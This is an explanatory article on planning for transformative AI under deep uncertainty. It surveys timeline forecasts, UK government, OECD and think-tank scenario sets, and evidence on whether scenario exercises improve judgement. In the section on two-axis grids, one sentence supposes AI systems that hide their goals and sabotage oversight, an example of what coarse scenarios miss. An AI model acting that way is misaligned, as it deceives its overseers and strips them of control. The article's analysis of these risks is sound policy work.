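# Scenario planning and risk thresholds for transformative AI under deep uncertainty

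## What is deep uncertainty, and why plan for several AI futures instead of forecasting one?

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write out several ways events could unfold, then check how a proposed policy would fare in each. A threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a harm becomes unacceptable or existing safeguards stop being enough. Planners have long used both tools for floods and epidemics. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have also written thresholds into their safety policies.

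*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, trace the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. They note that forecasters often define it by a measurable threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The more common term, *artificial general intelligence* or AGI, describes what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Transformative AI could arrive years after AGI, because a company could run AGI in its own data centres for that long before society changed much.

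### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk* from *uncertainty*, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities. A casino owner cannot predict where the next ball will land but can calculate the odds, which are all the owner needs over a year. Under uncertainty, in Knight's sense, nobody has a sound basis for estimating the odds. An entrepreneur with a wholly new product faces uncertainty because there are no similar cases to count.

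*Deep uncertainty* is wider. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- the model, meaning how the main forces at work affect one another;
- the probabilities of the important variables in that model;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

Because the definition says "cannot agree", it covers cases where every expert is confident but their views conflict. Five experts advising a minister may each hold firm and carefully reasoned probabilities about AI. If those probabilities conflict and there is no way to test which are right, the minister faces deep uncertainty. The minister's colleagues may also disagree about values, such as how much economic growth would justify a small chance of catastrophe, and better forecasts would not settle that.

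Planners also distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A *known unknown* is a question they can state but cannot yet answer, such as what share of AI research AI systems will carry out by the end of 2027. An *unknown unknown* is a question nobody has thought to ask, so examples come only with hindsight. In 2010, for instance, no planner could have asked how far the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would scale, because researchers first described it in 2017. Planners can build scenarios around known unknowns, but they can prepare for unknown unknowns only by keeping the means to adapt, such as spare money, staff who understand the technology and the legal power to change course.

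### Two ways of planning

The traditional approach is to *predict, then act*. In its crudest form, planners rank the possible futures by likelihood and prepare for the one at the top. Decision theorists do it more carefully. They give each future *s* a probability p(s), estimate how good the result u(a, s) would be if they took action *a* in that future, and choose the action with the highest expected value:

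EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Lempert and colleagues grant that this method is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. Climate policymakers have also learned a good deal from it about the trade-off between early and delayed action. But Lempert and colleagues object to using it for the distant future, because no one can know how likely a radical invention or a political upheaval is. Asking experts does not help much, since they consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Everyone involved can also see which probabilities favour which policy, so each side has a reason to pick the ones that suit it.

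The alternative is to *monitor and adapt*. Planners describe a range of plausible futures and choose early measures that work tolerably well across them. They also name signposts, the indicators that would show which future is arriving, and agree to revise the plan as these change. Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making, a set of computer methods for comparing policies across very many futures. Sarma and colleagues apply the idea to AI by matching each policy to its own kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a system can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells access to it. Help for displaced workers can respond to measured displacement, although governments need years to set up the funds and offices to deliver that help.

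An adaptive policy that does tolerably well in every future will usually do less well than the policy best suited to the future that actually comes. Adapting also fails if the warning signs appear too late for anyone to respond.

The scenario technique came from Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND in the 1950s and wrote out possible courses of a nuclear war so that officials would think about the ones they preferred to ignore. Planners at the oil company Shell adopted it around 1970, and it spread from there to other businesses.

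### Why AI timelines count as deeply uncertain

The best-known evidence about when experts expect advanced AI comes from surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues. In their 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The median date in a similar 2022 survey was 2060, so the estimate moved 13 years earlier in one year. For the full automation of labour, the median date moved from 2164 to 2116.

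That leaves 69 years between two events that sound almost the same. If machines can beat people at every task, it is hard to see which jobs would remain unautomated until the next century. In different parts of their review, Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires companies to deploy the technology, which takes time, and that respondents react strongly to how a question is worded. To the extent that wording causes the gap, the medians are a poor guide to when either event will happen. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, also quotes a warning from Grace and colleagues that the respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask".

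Other forecasting methods have not resolved the uncertainty either. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033, though the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. In an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of amateurs and from those of past predictions that had failed. The Forecasting Research Institute had skilled generalist forecasters and specialists debate the risk of extinction from AI for months, with rewards for persuading each other, and the two groups disagreed about as much at the end as at the start.

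Estimates that informed people gave in late 2026 are much earlier than those in the 2023 survey, but they still differ widely. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that a burst of AI-driven progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the same chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

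Even the slower estimate has changed. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil argued that it would take roughly another 30 years to fully automate remote work.

The AI Futures Project's published revisions show how quickly a careful forecast can go out of date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little and felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).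 Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

One outcome that a model gave a 4% chance is not enough reason to reject the model. METR's estimate was also imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Good forecasters should revise promptly, but their revisions create a problem for anyone who acted on the August numbers. A legislature that has just voted money for a slow transition cannot change course as quickly as a forecaster can change a median.

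### The disputes behind the dates

Sarma and colleagues find that differing definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But people also disagree when they share a definition and the same data. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, recorded a discussion between two of its researchers, including Erdil, whose timelines differed by factors of two or three. Sarma and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to three disputes about the model of the world, which is the part of deep uncertainty that more polling cannot remove.

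**Capability.** It is uncertain whether today's methods will reach general intelligence with more computing power and data, or whether the field needs new ideas. Those who expect scaling to suffice point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown by several orders of magnitude. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun answer that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. Optimists can now also point to a great deal of recent progress in mathematics. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous unsolved questions, by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. AI solved one of these problems in autumn 2026, after working on it for 88 hours.

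This has not ended the argument, because a proof starts from a question that someone else has posed. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years and that this will make research much easier without dramatically changing the nature of the models. Patel replies that AI research needs little new theory and mostly rewards persistence on well-defined problems, where current systems are strongest.

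**Diffusion.** Even if the capability exists, it is unclear how soon it would change the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but sign-ups are weak evidence of how deeply firms have reorganised around it. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. That comparison is imperfect, because sufficiently capable AI might help with its own installation, which electric motors could not do.

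**Takeoff speed** is how quickly AI improves once it does much of the work of AI research. Some people expect each advance to be visible before the next one comes. Others expect years of progress in months, perhaps inside a company and out of public view. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or insight to hold progress back for a decade or more. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether better AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of computing power, and for how long before returns ran out. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can still think superintelligence may come soon. Paul Christiano, who wrote the standard statement of the gradual view in 2018, said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming that nobody slows down.

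### One question, three tools

A forecast, a scenario and a threshold are easy to confuse because people often attach all three to the same event, such as the automation of AI research.

Lifland and colleagues forecast that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its automated ones. Anyone will be able to check this forecast by 2028.

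A scenario on the same subject might describe a company that hands nearly all its research to AI in 2028. Its systems improve steeply, but official productivity figures don't reflect this for a year. A regulator can use this scenario without believing it, by checking which existing reporting rules would have revealed the change. If none would have, the regulator has found a gap worth knowing about even if 2028 turns out quite differently.

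The threshold is the degree of automation at which existing safeguards stop being enough, perhaps because staff can no longer review what the systems are doing. It isn't tied to a date, and nobody has measured where it lies. Planners can instead pick a trigger, a measured level at which they agree to act. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, planners should revisit any assumption that there is plenty of time, though they doubt that such triggers should set off responses automatically. Anthropic reported, as Patel notes, that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Applying the rule to this figure takes some interpretation, because leading a piece of work may or may not be the same as substantially automating it.

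### The forecaster's reply

Forecasters have a good answer to all this, which is that planners rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. A group that writes four scenarios leaves out thousands of others and in practice treats them as having no chance of happening. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible and consequential, but calling a scenario plausible is already a judgement of its likelihood. Convergence Analysis, while arguing for scenarios, acknowledges that most strategies will work in some futures and fail in others, so someone has to decide which futures are likelier. If planners are weighting the scenarios anyway, it seems better to write the weights down so that others can dispute them and score their accuracy.

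This is correct, but a planner often needs much less than a full forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for very early superintelligence costs 3 units and would avert a loss of 10 if it came before 2029. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of superintelligence by then exceeds 30%. The government should therefore wait if it accepts Erdil's estimate of 20% but act if it accepts Kokotajlo's 50%, so the decision depends on whose estimate it uses. If the avertable loss is 100 instead, the break-even probability drops to 3%. Both estimates are far above that, so the government can act without settling who is right. In their debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo similarly agreed that society needs a workable plan on either estimate.

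But the answer now depends on the size of the loss. Sarma and colleagues warn that a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, while the downsides of precaution, such as research that nobody pursued, are hard to count. Parties who could not agree on the probability may also be unable to agree on the loss.

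## How are known unknowns turned into a set of scenarios?

People who cannot agree on probabilities can often agree on which open questions matter most. Scenario builders start from those questions, give each one a few possible answers, and look for combinations that would make a believable future. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating this work, lists the usual standards. Each scenario should be plausible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision at hand and challenging to what the organisation expects. The set should cover futures that differ in structure, rather than several versions of the same one. "Plausible" means only that the events could happen, so practitioners do not rank the scenarios in a set by likelihood.

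### From a list of factors to a handful of stories

Scenario builders first list the factors that could drive events, usually in a workshop with experts. For AI, the list might include the supply of chips, the cost of running a model, public opinion and the risk of war over Taiwan. They then rank the factors by importance and uncertainty. Factors that are very important but fairly predictable go into the background of every scenario. Those that are both important and highly uncertain become the *critical uncertainties*.

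Each critical uncertainty then becomes an axis, and the scenario builders describe its two ends. On an axis for access to AI, a few large companies might control the best models at one end, and anyone might be able to download them at the other. The ends should be extreme but still possible by the date of the scenario. Choosing one end of each axis gives the outline of a future.

Five such axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, too many to write up as scenarios. The builders therefore look for pairs of values that cannot occur together. Suppose they decide that AI cannot displace most office workers in a world where hardly any firm uses it. That pair fixes two axes and leaves three free, so ruling it out removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations and leaves 24. A second such pair, on two other axes, also rules out 8 combinations, but 2 of those contain the first pair too, because the two pairs together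 fix four axes and leave one free. Ruling out both pairs therefore removes 8 + 8 − 2 = 14 combinations and leaves 18.

The sum changes if the two pairs share an axis. If they have the same value on that axis, they overlap in 4 combinations, so they remove 12 in total. If they have opposite values, they cannot overlap, so they remove 16.

A few judgements about which pairs of values cannot occur together can therefore eliminate most combinations. Five factors, A to E, that can each be high or low give 32 combinations. Ruling out four pairs in a chain (A high with B high, B high with C high, and so on up to E) leaves 13. However, one mistaken judgement can wrongly exclude a quarter of the possibilities.

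Some scenario builders grade pairs of values for consistency before deciding which to remove. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of what human technology might look like from a great distance in the far future, scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and removed the inconsistent ones. The language model Claude supplied arguments about the pairs, but people made the final judgements.

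The scenario builders pick a few of the remaining combinations that differ widely from each other and are relevant to the decision. They then write a narrative for each, adding the causes, dates and details that the axes leave out.

### Two axes or many

Many workshops use only two axes, the two factors that the participants consider most uncertain. Crossing them gives a grid with four quadrants, and each quadrant becomes a scenario. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. One axis is whether the cartel of oil producers stays united, and the other is whether the Middle East stays at peace. In the quadrant with war and a united cartel, the United States resupplies its ally and the cartel answers with an embargo. In the quadrant with peace and a divided cartel, growth continues. (Shell's real scenarios dealt with oil supply and producers'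 revenues, not war, but its managers had already worked through a disruption when the 1973 embargo came.)

A two-by-two grid is easy to explain and remember, and four people can each write up one quadrant. But it omits whatever is not on its two axes. Suppose the axes for AI are the speed of progress and the number of leading developers. A government would want quite different plans for a future in which AI systems do what their operators intend and one in which they hide their goals and sabotage oversight, yet the two could both fall in the quadrant with fast progress and few developers.

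*Morphological analysis* keeps more axes. It lists the possible values of each uncertainty and removes the combinations that contradict themselves, as in the arithmetic above. The work grows with the number of axes and values. Five two-valued axes give 40 pairs of values to check, while six five-valued axes give 375. With finer scales, each check also eliminates a smaller share of the combinations. Six five-valued axes yield 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and ruling out one pair removes 625 of them, or 4%, compared with 25% when every axis has two values. Builders who want fine scales must therefore rely more on taste to select scenarios.

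Checking pairs of values also misses contradictions that only appear among three. For example, any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three: one company is at least a year ahead of all others; the leading company is American; the best Chinese company is less than a year behind the best American one.

A combination that passes every check may still not make a good story. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) makes this point about cross-impact balance, a related technique in which experts judge how each factor affects the others. Consistency in that technical sense is necessary for a coherent narrative but not sufficient, because the factors may rest on assumptions that clash when someone tries to tell the story.

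Both methods also describe only how a future ends, but a planner choosing which warning signs to watch needs the order of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues try to fix this by having a program search for sequences of events. The user specifies who can do what to whom, under which conditions, and the maximum number of events. The program returns one scenario for every distinct ending it can reach. Six countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or at peace, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 endings are possible. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program found 8. Together, the 8 scenarios include wars between five of the pairs, among them all three wars that broke out among these countries by January 2026.

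That result is better than most workshops could achieve, but Abdelwahed and colleagues published their rules and their choice of countries after the wars happened. In a second case, on shipping routes, the program found the 2021 Suez Canal blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

### The British government's scenarios

The fullest official example for AI comes from the UK Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice. It built its first set quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method in detail. Over 70 experts from industry, universities and government took part in workshops and reviews. The team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It described two extremes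 for each, which gave the 32 combinations in the worked example. It then tested every extreme against every other and removed the implausible combinations, which left 13. The experts voted, and the team chose the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

The team then restored the detail it had removed by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. *AI Disappoints* scored 1 on capability. *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, in which capable open-source models caused serious harm through misuse and accidents, scored 5 on both capability and access but 1 on safety. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 on global cooperation.

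The Government Office for Science's June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, keeps most of this structure. Working with the UK's AI Security Institute and science ministry, the Office split job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what happens to their jobs. That made six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale. The five new scenarios fall into three trajectories for AI capability by 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

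| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The extra axes are useful because a minister who watched only capability could not always tell which scenario was arriving. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, for example, have the same capability score and almost identical descriptions of what AI can do. In Augmented Growth, firms use AI mainly to produce more, people stay involved in most tasks, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, firms use AI to replace staff, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad.

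The Office gives no likelihoods for the scenarios because it argues that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve deep uncertainty. The scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, and the Office expects the real future to mix elements of several or to move from one to another. Their probabilities would therefore not add up to 100%, and each scenario is so detailed that it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. A department could instead assign its own probabilities to the three trajectories, which do not overlap, since by 2030 progress will have slowed, continued or taken off.

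The scenarios also leave out any new action by the UK government. If a scenario already included a new AI law, officials could not use it to find out what would happen without that law or with a different one. The first report called this approach "policy off", and the Government Office for Science admitted that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Reading a scenario as a forecast would therefore make the future look worse than it is likely to be. Other governments do act in the 2026 set. In Take-Off, for instance, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership.

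Departments adapt the set to their own needs. According to the Government Office for Science, the Department of Health and Social Care decided it did not need to explore whether advanced AI would exist. It assumed high capability, so it kept the three more advanced scenarios and dropped the two slow ones.

### The slowest future, six months on

The claims about the slowest future are the easiest to check early. If a scenario for 2030 includes a task that AI still can't do, one success before then refutes that part of the scenario, whereas a claim that AI will be able to do the task by 2030 can't be refuted until then.

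The 2023 set has already failed this check. At its lowest capability setting, AI in 2030 consisted of "call and response" systems that answered a person's request under human oversight. By 2026 the Government Office for Science described systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. It therefore raised the bottom of the scale. A score of 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, so scores from the two sets are not comparable. At the new minimum, AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones and is not fully reliable. It supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs or learn continuously once deployed".

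In mathematics, the part about breakthroughs lasted about four months. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

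Alpöge guided the system and people chose both problems, so it did not act autonomously. But the Office also wrote that AI in its slow scenarios would remain limited at producing novel insights, which is hard to reconcile with a new construction that specialists had failed to find for years. It mentions mathematics as a field in which AI far outperforms experts only from the middle trajectory upwards. In mathematics, the systems of late 2026 therefore already look more like the Office's middle trajectory than its lowest.

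The part about open-ended work has held up much better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard expected of Epoch AI employees, and no model met it on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

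One organisation did this work and judged the results itself, against a high standard. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. But the failures are the ones that the Office expected to persist in a slow future, and they fit its reason, that developers can train AI most efficiently where a computer can check the answer. A program can check a proof, but not whether a researcher has picked the right finding to put first.

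The proofs and Epoch AI's test leave the rest of the minimum unsettled. A system can prove a theorem without keeping any new skill, so the claim about continuous learning stands for now. In the slow scenarios, AI also speeds up AI research without fully automating it, which agrees with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

A department can still use Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but it should rewrite their paragraphs on capability. A slow future now starts from AI that is better than specialists at proofs but worse than a competent employee at open-ended research. The check also exposes a weakness in using a single score for capability, which suits abilities that rise together, because in 2026 they diverged.

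### Other ways to divide up the future

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can handle this unevenness. Its four trajectories differ only in the pace of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper describes each trajectory with nine indicators, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. Because the indicators can diverge, each trajectory also has two variants. In one variant of the stall, AI gets better at solving problems in narrow fields such as coding and mathematics, including theorem-proving, but these gains do not carry over to other work. This variant is closer to the split between the proofs and Epoch AI's results than anything in the British set, though the models of 2026 are far more capable overall than those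 it describes.

The OECD's slowest trajectory went out of date even faster. Hobbs and colleagues quantify each trajectory, which makes it easier to check. Their measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For software tasks at a 50% success rate, they give mid-2030 figures of 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates. They used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's measurements had reached about 12 hours that month, already above the 4 hours given for stalled progress.

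The OECD doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios either. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but thought a wide range of outcomes was possible. The OECD scenarios cover only what AI can do, so a user must work out the effects on jobs, security and international relations.

In July 2025 the Centre for Futures Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios made with a third method. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster. Readers can compare that definition with events, and the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate falls short of it. One factor CFG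 dropped was whether a leading company would cross a threshold in its own safety policy without the required protections. CFG thought this mattered mainly through its effect on other factors, such as the chance of a treaty.

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. CFG describes four exclusions, three ruling out a pair of answers and one ruling out a set of three, which by themselves leave 210 combinations. CFG narrowed these to about ten storylines, and then to five scenarios with alternative endings, by grouping similar futures and judging which ones policymakers most needed to see. It wrote the scenarios year by year, and some share the same opening until one event sends them in different directions. This format adds the order of events, which a combination of answers lacks, and shows readers which event to watch for. CFG modeled its scenarios partly on earlier work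 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a single detailed storyline.

Earlier researchers were more willing to estimate likelihoods. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023), in *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence*, surveyed public- and private-sector experts, who rated possible developments in AI by impact and likelihood. The experts were less certain about a single powerful AI agent than about a world of many interacting systems. Planners can use such ratings as initial weights, although experts' poor record at predicting the timing of AI progress is a reason to treat them as tentative. Convergence Analysis builds its scenarios from strategic questions, such as how soon and how abruptly transformative AI will arrive. Its purpose is to compare strategies for avoiding catastrophe, so scenarios in which AI only falls short of investors' expectations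 are less useful to it.

### Do the axes decide the result?

A sceptic can argue, with a good deal of evidence, that all these groups' conclusions reflect their starting assumptions. The Government Office for Science lists a continued increase in AI capabilities as a key finding, but it set the bottom of its capability scale above the level of mid-2026 systems, so every scenario had to show an increase. The OECD, which allowed for a stall, reports no such finding. The Office uses job losses as a scenario axis, CFG treats them as a by-product, and the OECD's trajectories omit them.

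The choice of which scenarios to include matters as much as the choice of axes. In 2023 the Government Office for Science left out any largely favourable future because most experts thought one would require government action. In 2026 it added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture, still without assuming any UK policy. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models are available to all and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. It did not consider those futures unlikely, so their absence is not evidence that open models lead to large-scale misuse.

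The pair of values that CFG prints beside that exclusion describes open models with inadequate guardrails, the opposite of the case its text excludes. This may be only a misprint, but a planner who copied the printed rule would remove the dangerous scenarios and keep the safe ones.

A weakness that shows up in several scenario sets built on different axes is less likely to come from any one choice of axes. But these sets are not independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also contributed to CFG's scenarios and advised on or reviewed the British update. CFG took the first British set as support for its choice of method, and its researchers met regularly with other scenario builders in a network that Convergence Analysis founded.

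The objection defeats any argument that counts scenarios, but it weakens a stress test much less. Job displacement scores 3 or more in three of the five British scenarios, and we cannot infer from this how probable it is. If a plan for retraining workers fails in Transformation Economy because tax revenue falls just as demand for support rises, the plan has that weakness regardless of how the Office chose the scenario. However, a stress test cannot reveal a weakness that would appear only in a future nobody wrote. In the 2026 set, the scenario with the highest capability score also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. The 2023 set included a future with very capable AI and a safety score of 4, but the update lowered that score to 1 when it merged two of the old scenarios. A department that wants to test its plans against AI that is both far more capable than experts and reliably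 under control must now write that scenario itself.

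## Do storylines and exercises improve judgement?

A stress test is worth running only if the people who run it then make better decisions. Frith and Tapinos (2020) observe that most writing on scenario planning describes how to run the process and asserts that it works, but rarely offers evidence of how a given step leads to a given result. Advocates usually cite Shell and the 1973 oil crisis instead.

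### What Shell saw coming

In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners in Shell's London office, drew up a range of scenarios for the oil business. According to the historian Madureira (2014), they charted each producing country's government income from oil, how much of that income the country could absorb, how fast its reserves were running down and what it stood to gain from high production. They concluded that producers would soon hold back supply while demand was growing and the industry had no spare capacity. A steep price rise therefore appeared in every future they thought possible. In May 1973, five months before the war that led to the oil embargo, they began to concentrate on that scenario.

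Shell (2013), in a book about its scenarios, claims its managers were mentally prepared for the crisis because they had already imagined it. Madureira's account supports part of this. Most official and corporate experts in Europe and the United States expected oil to cost between $3 and $4.50 a barrel by 1985, in 1971 prices. The average after the two oil shocks of the 1970s was about $10. Wack's team expected the price to double to $5 by 1975 and reach $7 or $8 by 1985, so it was right about the direction when most experts were wrong. But the team thought the trouble would probably start in 1975 or later, when the existing price agreements ran out. Instead, the price quadrupled within months, and the team had not foreseen the recession and inflation that followed.

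James Akins, who ran the energy office at the US State Department, reached much the same conclusion without building any scenarios. He spoke fluent Arabic, had long had inside knowledge of the region's governments and reasoned from recent history. He and Wack's team both understood the producers' interests well, which may explain their success better than any method does.

Scenarios may have helped more with persuading the audience. According to Madureira, Wack's work changed how Shell's managers thought, while Akins found little support in the State Department and even less in the White House. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* describes Wack's aim as changing managers' picture of the world, not predicting events. But an oil company has its own reasons to listen to a warning about oil, so this one comparison between a company and a government can't prove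 much.

The larger problem is that people remember Shell's scenarios because they came close to what happened. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using the technique, so hundreds of exercises must have gone uncited. Shell's later record is also less impressive. One critic argued in E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* that its scenarios had missed the threat of a collapse in demand like the one the pandemic caused.

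### What the experiments found

In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a researcher in strategy and decision-making, published some of the first experiments on scenarios. He asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and to put a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so scenarios seemed to reduce overconfidence.

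That result has two gaps. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the truth falls inside them about as often as the forecaster expects. Schoemaker's study also had no control group, and *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) contrasts it on this point with a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek that did. In that experiment, psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades, and those who read scenarios became more confident than those who did not.

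Few studies have checked forecasts against what happened. *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (Gökmen, 2022) reviews 21 studies of effectiveness, including an early one that made this comparison. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave 82 business students a graph of past sales and asked for forecasts. Some students also received an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middling scenario. These students felt more confident, but their forecasts were no more accurate and the outcomes surprised them just as much.

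Scenarios did better in an experiment on decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

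Evidence from real companies is weaker. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis reported from two exploratory studies that firms using scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues note that the cause could run the other way, since stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. The firms that used it also tended to do worse at customer service, and some of the performance measures were the firms' own ratings.

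Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments at workshops for American transport agencies. Executives, officials and other experts assessed real investments in roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert recommended for or against an investment and said how confident they were. They did this a few days before the workshop, after working through one scenario, and again after hearing how the investments fared in all the scenarios.

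At the second workshop, held at a port, the experts changed 69% of their 285 judgements after seeing all the scenarios, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. They became surer about some investments and less sure about others.

The results after a single scenario are more troubling. The researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation. When experts changed their views on an investment that was useful in their assigned scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed views. When the investment was wasteful in that scenario, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% for all changed views. Suppose one expert is assigned a scenario with booming trade and another is assigned a slump. Neither has learned anything about the next 30 years from the assignment, yet the first is likely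 to leave keener on building docks. Some of this effect may come from the method, because the same experts voted on which investments were useful in their scenario, but a good part of it is probably persuasion.

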